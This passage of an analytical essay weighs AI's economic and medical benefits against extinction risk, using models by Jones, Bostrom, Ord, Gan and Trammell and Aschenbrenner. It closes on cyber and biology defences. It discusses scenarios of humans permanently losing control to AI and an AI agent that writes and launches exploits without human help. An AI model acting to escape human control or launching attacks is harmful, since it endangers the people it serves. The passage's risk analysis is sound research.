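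Fruits and Stout report a 2023 estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani that AI could raise global GDP by 7%, or about $7 trillion a year. Using the earlier illustrative value of $11 quadrillion for all lives, that gain would offset a 0.06% yearly risk of everyone dying.

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public how fast they expected the American economy to grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical government and private forecasts. If AI caused all of that extra growth and it lasted ten years, GDP would be about 5% higher, close to the OECD's low estimate.

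Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 15% in the fastest scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI won't by itself resolve that disagreement.

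Models that project very fast growth have to assume how much firms will invest in research. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, assumes a single planner who counts all the benefits of research, including those that spill over to others. Private firms would invest less because they don't collect those spillovers, and developers have less reason to do research when more of its value goes to others. *GATE* therefore warns that its growth path may be much too high, and it offers a setting that makes research less productive.

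Productivity figures don't yet show which forecast is right. Imas cites an early 2026 analysis by Jason Furman, a former White House economist, who found that American output per hour had risen 2.8% in a year and was 2.2% above a pre-pandemic forecast. Furman came to think AI was part of the reason. But by the third quarter of 2026, growth over the previous year had slowed to 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mainly to older causes. Even if AI accounted for the whole 2.2% and the rest of the economy had gained as much, the benefit would be about $640 billion a year, enough to offset a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.019%.

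Company executives report smaller gains. In a survey of nearly 750 executives, summarised by Imas, they said AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and other services. Much of this came from new products and better ways of reaching customers. Some of those customers may have come from rivals, which would make the gain to the economy smaller than the firms' answers suggest.

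### Harms to outsiders

AI also harms people who neither buy nor sell it, and some of those harms can be estimated in dollars. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated that air pollution from powering American data centres could cause about $20 billion a year in health damage by around the end of the decade. Data centres do much besides AI, so the figure for AI alone is probably lower. Subtracting the full $20 billion would reduce Acemoglu's $190 billion to $170 billion but barely change the larger forecasts.

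Climate damage is harder to treat as a fixed sum. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models AI's effects through faster productivity growth and automation. If a larger economy produces more emissions, the damage rises with the benefit, so an analyst who assumes high growth should also assume more climate damage.

It is hard to estimate how much AI adds to fraud. Americans reported to the FBI about $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, but that total includes crimes that didn't involve AI, and many victims never report their losses.

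If AI surpasses people at most tasks, the experts in Karger and colleagues' survey expect it to eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. GDP forecasts already account for the output those workers would have produced, so subtracting their wages would count the loss twice. But GDP doesn't include the distress of losing a job, and the people who gain from AI would compensate few of the workers who lose theirs.

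Misinformation and election interference are even harder to price, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to lead to successful claims in court. Leaving them out of the total treats their cost as zero.

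## How do longer lives and faster growth weigh against a risk of extinction?

In the forecasts so far, AI adds at most about 14% to American GDP over ten years. Some economists and AI developers think AI could do far more, such as make the economy grow 10% a year or double the length of human life. The break-even formula doesn't make sense for gains that large.

The benefits of faster growth can't be measured by simply adding up income, because an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. An extra $1,000 a year matters a great deal to someone who lives on $10,000 and hardly at all to someone who lives on $10 million. Suppose AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year forever, and we treated all dollars as equally valuable. At a discount rate of 3%, income would grow faster than discounting shrinks it, so the total benefit would be infinite, and any chance of killing everyone, short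 of certainty, would seem acceptable.

### How quickly extra money loses its value

Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts what a person consumes in a year into welfare. Charles Jones, whose 1% benchmark appears in the earlier calculations, uses one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In his function, a number called risk aversion (γ, or gamma) sets how quickly the welfare from an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, another dollar adds half as much welfare as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

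Jones spreads a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) over 40 years, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. That is about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's average and death counts as zero, then with γ at 2 the welfare from a year of life is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

A year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5 and doubling it again to 6.75, but it can never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today, while death would take away all of its value. With γ at 1, the function is logarithmic, so each doubling adds about 0.7 however rich people already are, and there is no ceiling.

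### The condition for using AI

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and gives later dates less weight. If consumption per person grows at rate g and people die at rate m, total welfare is

U(g, m) = N₀ × [ū ÷ (ρ − b + m) + (c₀^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)) ÷ (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)].

N₀ is the population today, c₀ is today's consumption per person, ρ is the discount rate and b is the birth rate. The constant ū, which was 7 in the example, is the ceiling on yearly welfare when γ is above 1.

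AI changes growth and mortality but brings a one-time probability δ (delta) that everyone dies immediately. Using it raises expected welfare if

U(g₀, m₀) < (1 − δ) × U(g_AI, m_AI).

The left side is welfare without AI, where growth is g₀ and mortality is m₀. The right side is welfare with AI's growth and mortality, g_AI and m_AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which using AI still raises expected welfare:

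δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) ÷ U(g_AI, m_AI).

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, and he sets ρ − b at 1%. With γ at 2, welfare per person without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. Welfare without AI is 4.9% lower than this, so the risk cutoff is 4.9%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
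|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The cutoff depends heavily on γ. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) reports that measurements of people's behaviour give a γ of around 1.5. With that value, the cutoff is about 10% for growth alone.

A 1% risk is below every cutoff in the table, but those cutoffs assume growth of 10% a year, five times the normal rate. The median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues was 2.5%. If AI raised growth from 2% to 2.5% forever, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 0.85% with γ at 2 and 0.4% with γ at 3, so a 1% risk would not be justified in either case.

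Jones expects the AI that could transform living standards to be the AI most likely to threaten extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which people keep making the key decisions. AI then poses no existential risk, but growth doesn't accelerate massively because human decisions hold the economy back.

Jones also has a simpler model in which the danger lasts as long as the AI runs. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile if that chance, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is less than 10%. At first a year of life is worth 6 times consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, and eventually the risk outweighs the growth.

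With logarithmic utility, that happens only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ at 2, it happens after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. A yearly risk of 2% costs 12% from the start, so the AI isn't worth using even with logarithmic utility.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. People in rich countries, where the leading developers are, may therefore want more caution than people in poor ones.

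### Why longer lives count for more than money

Infinite consumption barely raises the cutoff when welfare has a ceiling. When γ is 2, the cutoff is 4.9% with 10% growth and 7.1% with infinite wealth from the first day. The difference is small because 10% growth would bring people close to the ceiling within a few decades, and ordinary growth would get them there eventually.

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because the years AI could add and the years it threatens are both years of life. At his discount rate, the future is worth 50 years of life per person at normal mortality and about 67 if mortality halves. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years lowers their expected value to about 50, so halving mortality alone is worth a risk of about 25%, however rich people are.

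But the assumed medical gain is enormous. Jones gives everyone the same 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years, and halving that chance doubles it to 200. In reality, an adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would make a 68-year-old about as likely to die as a 60-year-old is now and add about eight years to life. If AI raised life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 to 108 years and brought 10% growth, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be about 8.5% instead of 29%.

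The result also depends on how much the future counts. Jones tried a much lower discount rate with infinite consumption. Without a medical gain, the cutoff fell to 3.1% with γ at 2 and 0.9% with γ at 3, because extinction would destroy a larger future. When AI also halved mortality, the cutoff rose above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Part of that increase comes from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. He shows that the argument holds without a growing birth rate or endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, someone who simply adds up years of life would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

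People disagree about how much extra lives should count. Harsimony tried versions of the model in which AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff was 52% if every extra person counted equally, but 8% if extra people counted for much less as the population grew.

Jones's social planner also treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everybody dies as equally bad, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people disagree, which could justify lower cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to disagree: people who care about more than themselves can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

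Even so, the medical gains needed to offset a modest risk are small. A 1% chance of immediate death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by 0.4 years, or about five months. AI could offset that by extending everyone's life by five months, or by about nine months at a 3% discount rate, because the extra time comes at the end of life. This would be much easier to achieve than the $1 trillion a year in consumer benefits needed to offset the same risk.

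### What AI has done for health so far

No one has shown that AI has lengthened the average life by five months. A breast-screening trial in Sweden is among the best evidence of a medical benefit because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without more false alarms.

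Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is a drop in the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which are often dangerous. In the trial, that number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

Breast cancer kills about 42,000 American women a year, roughly 1.4% of all deaths in the country. Preventing all of these deaths, a far larger benefit than the trial's, would lower the mortality rate in Jones's model from 1% to 0.986%. With γ at 2 and no extra growth, that would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 0.7%.

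The case for large medical gains therefore depends on what future systems might discover. A new drug also has to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world, so even a major discovery would take years to lower the average death rate.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes much larger medical gains than Jones does. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers AI that is far more capable than people and might cure ageing. Bostrom compares building such a system to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and about 170,000 people around the world already die every day.

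His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it works, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

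The 97% cutoff comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average 40, the same calculation would give 33%. Discounting at 3% a year would also lower the original cutoff, to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

The model also assumes that the medicine works whenever the AI doesn't kill everyone. If survivors of the launch had only a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life, and otherwise had their normal 40 years, the cutoff would be 77% without discounting and 7% at a 3% discount rate.

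### How long to wait

Bostrom thinks the real choice is when to launch, rather than whether to launch now or never. In his later models, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people continue to die while they wait, so the best launch date balances the two. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% of its current level each year. Without discounting, the average life is longest if the launch comes after about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by just under 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would have survived the launch.

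Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. He also makes each extra year matter slightly less as lives get longer. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
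| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the danger is extreme, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

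Research may also speed up once the finished system exists, because scientists can test it directly and use it in their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, then slower progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

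### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom became known for arguing that extinction would be especially terrible because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. Leaving those lives out removes the main reason to treat extinction as worse than other deaths.

Giving future people even a little weight justifies a longer wait before launch. One commenter on LessWrong supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they would then wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

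Another commenter on the forum version pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete account of morality. He thinks this view may be part of a better one, so its implications are worth working out. He left the effects on future generations for later work. Häggström finds this inadequate because a policymaker may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualification.

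Häggström and the forum critics also doubt that people want what the model maximises. Many people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and might refuse a large risk of extinction even for a thousand years of life. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. That answer applies only to relatives who are already alive and doesn't address a wish for humanity to survive.

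The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, which a heart patient gives before the operation. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. Bostrom replies that calculating the consequences can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is fair, but then his calculation can't justify a launch by a company that nobody authorised.

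An average gain may also be shared unevenly. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. But he doesn't examine who would receive the new medicine. If only the rich could afford it, the people with the strongest reason to hurry would bear the risk and get little in return.

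One forum critic imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, though most people would find the launch monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% is the risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, and that this doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable. He added that people may object to killing a random part of the population even if the average outcome is the same.

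The assumed medical gains drew criticism too. Bostrom calculates what would happen if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He agrees that people could wait much longer for safer AI in that case, and says less advanced AI might speed up such research. Curing ageing without superintelligence would weaken the main reason for taking the risk.

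### AI now or safer AI later

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% both come from comparing AI with no AI ever. If society can have the same AI later with less risk, it gets most of the benefits either way, and by waiting it loses only those it would have had during the delay.

About 62 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would result in 31 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. If each death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if one counted years of life instead, because most people who die in a normal year are old.

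The same reasoning can change the answer in Jones's model. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. With γ at 2, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 29%, so using AI now is much better than never using it. But waiting five years would be better still if the delay brought the risk below about 7.6%. Showing that the risk is under 29% is therefore not enough to show that AI should be used now rather than later.

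Tom Houlden tested short pauses in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In one version, AI brings 30% growth while it runs and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value, and then only if it achieved the larger reduction or people discounted the future less. With γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, at 2, society would run the AI for only about five years in any case, so the benefit of a slightly lower yearly risk would be smaller than the loss from the delay. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%.

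Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected those results. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

Waiting may also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that might turn out to have harmful uses after many industries have come to depend on it. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the harm exists. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is some evidence of safety, so after 20 such years the probability that the harm exists falls to about 8%.

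The best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because they assume that the harm grows along with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes later output more valuable relative to today's, so less is lost by a short delay. If the harm is smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses and faster growth makes it better to adopt faster.

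The 40- and 60-year figures aren't forecasts for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman measure harm as lost output, not deaths, and treat each unit of output as equally valuable. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. If most warnings come from using AI, people will learn less by going slowly. And nobody can learn from an extinction, so waiting helps only if tests or smaller accidents reveal the danger first.

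A badly designed pause could raise the risk. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers or countries. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so that progress jumped suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and people would then lose all the benefits, not just a few years of them.

The economist Li Gan has estimated how much AI's customers would lose if developers delayed AI to do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a leading laboratory that first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows its original development plan up to a year late. The supply of computing power quadruples in a year, so a plan delayed by a year needs an eighth of the laboratory's computers instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest for more safety research.

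In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the chance that humans permanently lose control, which might not kill everyone. The 8% is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much danger a month of safety research removes.

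Gan doesn't compare the two sides in money, but the July 2026 estimate of American users' surplus, $183 billion a year, allows a rough comparison. Losing 13% of that surplus over five years would come to about $119 billion, enough to offset a 0.0035% chance of killing all Americans. AI services would probably become much more valuable over those five years. If they were worth 100 times as much, the loss would offset a risk of 0.35%, while the delay in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points.

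## Could AI lower other catastrophic risks by as much as it adds?

Delaying AI would also prolong any danger that AI would have removed. During the delay, people could die in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that AI might have helped prevent.

Suppose AI adds a probability p of extinction and removes a probability r of extinction from other causes. The net expected damage is

(p − r) × number of people × VSL.

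The number of people and the value of a statistical life (VSL) affect the size of this sum but not its sign. Whether a life is valued at $10 million or $14.1 million, AI does net harm if p is larger than r and net good if p is smaller, so nobody has to decide how much consumer surplus equals a death.

The value of life cancels out only if both catastrophes would kill the same people at about the same time. Other dangers slightly reduce the harm AI can do, because some of the people it could have killed will already have died of something else. Jones would include those dangers in his model by discounting the future more heavily, and he expects them to make little difference if they are small.

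### Ord's estimates for the next century

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the main existential risks over 100 years in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His figures are one author's judgement, and the forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses them one by one.

| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
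| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as lasting tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's total is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 7%, though the other items in the table add up to about 9%, partly because he rounds his figures.

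If AI adds a 10% risk of catastrophe and removes all of the 7% risk from other sources, the total still rises by 3 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of $102 trillion for Americans alone. If the other risks add up to 9% instead of 7%, the total rises by 1 point. So if AI is as dangerous as Ord thinks, it can't offset the risk it adds, even by removing every other risk.

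If AI adds a 2% risk of catastrophe but halves the other risks, from 7% to 3.5%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 93% to about 94.6%. To offset the 2% it adds, AI would have to remove about 27% of the other risks.

That result depends on counting people who aren't born yet. If the 7% is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.07% a year, or 2.8% over the 40 years a typical person has left. A catastrophe at a random time in those 40 years would take 20 years of life from that person on average, while an immediate AI catastrophe would take all 40. For people alive today, removing every other danger would therefore offset a one-time AI risk of only about 1.4%, which is less than the 2% the AI adds.

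Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and the essay's author thinks even that range is too narrow. If AI's risk were 3% and the other risks came to 21%, AI could be worthwhile even if it removed only a small part of them. Ord also counts permanent collapse and lasting tyranny as existential catastrophes, while the risk charge covers only deaths. His figures are for a future that includes AI, so his pandemic estimate may already allow for some of the help that AI gives to attackers or defenders.

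In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new risk estimates and said that none of the old ones had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower part of the expected range and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming those emissions would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the last American-Russian arms treaty due to expire in 2026. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

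### Why only yearly dangers make delay costly

Pandemics and nuclear war threaten people every year, so waiting ten years for AI means ten more years of exposure to those risks. A one-time danger from introducing AI needn't grow during that wait, and safety research may reduce it.

If other catastrophic risks total 0.07% a year, delaying AI by one year lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.07 percentage points, even if AI would remove all of those risks. The delay is worthwhile if a year of research lowers AI's own risk by more than that. If research cuts AI's risk by a tenth of its current level each year, society should wait until the risk falls to about 0.7%. From Bostrom's starting risk of 50%, that would take about 40 years. His own answer was nine years, because he also counts ordinary deaths, which far outnumber the expected deaths from these catastrophes.

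A single government might accept much more risk than humanity should. If it feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and thought AI would protect it, it would launch the AI once the AI's risk fell to about 9%.

Some dangers from AI also continue from year to year. If anyone can download a model that helps make a virus, people face that danger for as long as the model is useful. Delaying such a model lowers this part of the risk because people are exposed to it for fewer years.

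### Can faster growth make extinction less likely?

If other dangers add risk every year, faster progress might lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it usually does, even if it makes the next few years riskier.

Suppose that at some stage of technology the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 2.5%. For all stages together,

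total risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ Ȧ dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of survival is e raised to the power of minus this total.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen no matter how fast progress is. If the risk does fall, faster progress brings the safer period closer. Stopping progress is the worst choice in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because the risk then continues forever. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

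This doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer people will pay more for safety because, as in Jones's model, they value their lives more relative to consumption. In their second model, better technology always adds danger, but people can reduce it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible:

yearly danger = constant × A^α × x^β.

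Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, α (alpha) sets how quickly technology adds danger, and β (beta) sets how quickly giving up consumption reduces it. People might give up consumption by banning a risky process or paying for a system that detects pandemics early.

If β is larger than α, and the risk aversion γ from Jones's model is above 1, the danger rises and then falls fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

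Faster growth can still improve the chance of long-term survival only slightly. In one illustrative example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, technology grows by 2% a year, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Moving technology ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI made this jump possible but carried a one-time extinction risk above about 1.1%, it would make survival less likely overall. The example suggests that a decade of general progress can justify only a small risk from AI.

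### When faster growth raises the risk

The argument assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. If AI brought engineered viruses forward by ten years and vaccines by only two, people would spend longer exposed to viruses they had no vaccine for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which safety improves with time at a pace that can't be sped up. In that example, speeding up the dangerous technology enough lowers the chance of long-term survival to zero.

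The argument is also weaker for dangers that come from introducing new technology, as AI's one-time risk does. If progress becomes twice as fast, the danger lasts half as long, so the total stays the same if the yearly danger doubles and rises by half if it triples. More generally, if the yearly danger is proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta), faster progress lowers the total only when ζ is below 1.

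Safety spending can relax that condition. Once people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model if

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1).

The limit rises from 1 to 3 when β and γ are both 2, but this assumes that one safety measure can protect against several dangers. Testing wastewater for new diseases works that way, because the same test can catch a leak from any number of laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

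The model also assumes that governments choose the best safety policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result can weaken or reverse if governments don't. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The objection is serious for AI, because developers and governments are racing one another.

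According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the danger in the early draft came from consumption, when the worst risks are more likely to come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model addresses his criticism, because its danger comes from technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but it doesn't show that AI removes more danger than it adds. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because richer societies regulate more strictly, so a charge on dangerous AI work fits their argument.

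### Cybersecurity

Computer security provides the most evidence on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

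Fixing the flaws takes much longer, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In November, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public register of flaws. He counted 5,276 valid, non-duplicate flaws, and 217 of them, about 4%, had been fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity reported in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September.

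The register probably misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them, and companies tend to repair their own software faster. Some of the reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws. Anthropic warns that the period in which people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly "presents new risks".

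Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a clear jump in Mythos's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw) and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos is much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search.

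The best-documented improvement is therefore in writing working exploits, a skill that both attackers and defenders need. A working exploit proves to defenders that a flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms. Anthropic tries to separate the two uses by controlling who gets access. In one test of 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked 46 for users approved only for defensive work. For users approved to carry out test attacks, the safeguards blocked none, and the same model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

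Such controls work only while attackers lack similar models. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think governments can keep these abilities from malicious users. Google has since found an attack system that exploits already patched flaws without human help, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. *A Mythos moment?*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz for the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders but that the costs may favour attackers.

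Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers, a count of repaired flaws can't be converted into a value of r. Most software flaws lead to theft or disruption rather than catastrophe, and Ord's list has no separate entry for cyberattacks. Better security could stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous AI model, but that would reduce AI's own risk, which lowers p rather than raising r.

### Biology

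Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger on Ord's list apart from AI, so they are where AI could reduce the risk most. Faster vaccine development would help. Ord notes that before Covid, the fastest vaccine took ten years to develop, but several Covid vaccines were ready within one. AI has already transformed some basic biology. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted those of 200 million, though Ord sees no direct effect on existential risk.

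Ord is more excited about technologies that protect people from diseases nobody has seen before. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a patient's sample or a city's wastewater to look for new pathogens. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can clean the air in offices and schools. Unlike Mythos, research on these defences doesn't help attackers. But filters and lamps depend more on money and installation than on AI, so AI could get only part of the credit.

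Ord expects language models to make attacks easier by enabling more people to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested part of this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

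The trial is somewhat reassuring about novices, but today's models are more capable, and people with training might benefit more from them. The trial also covers only the danger AI adds. If a chatbot can't help a novice make a virus, p is smaller, but the risk from viruses made without a chatbot stays the same.

### How much danger would AI have to remove?

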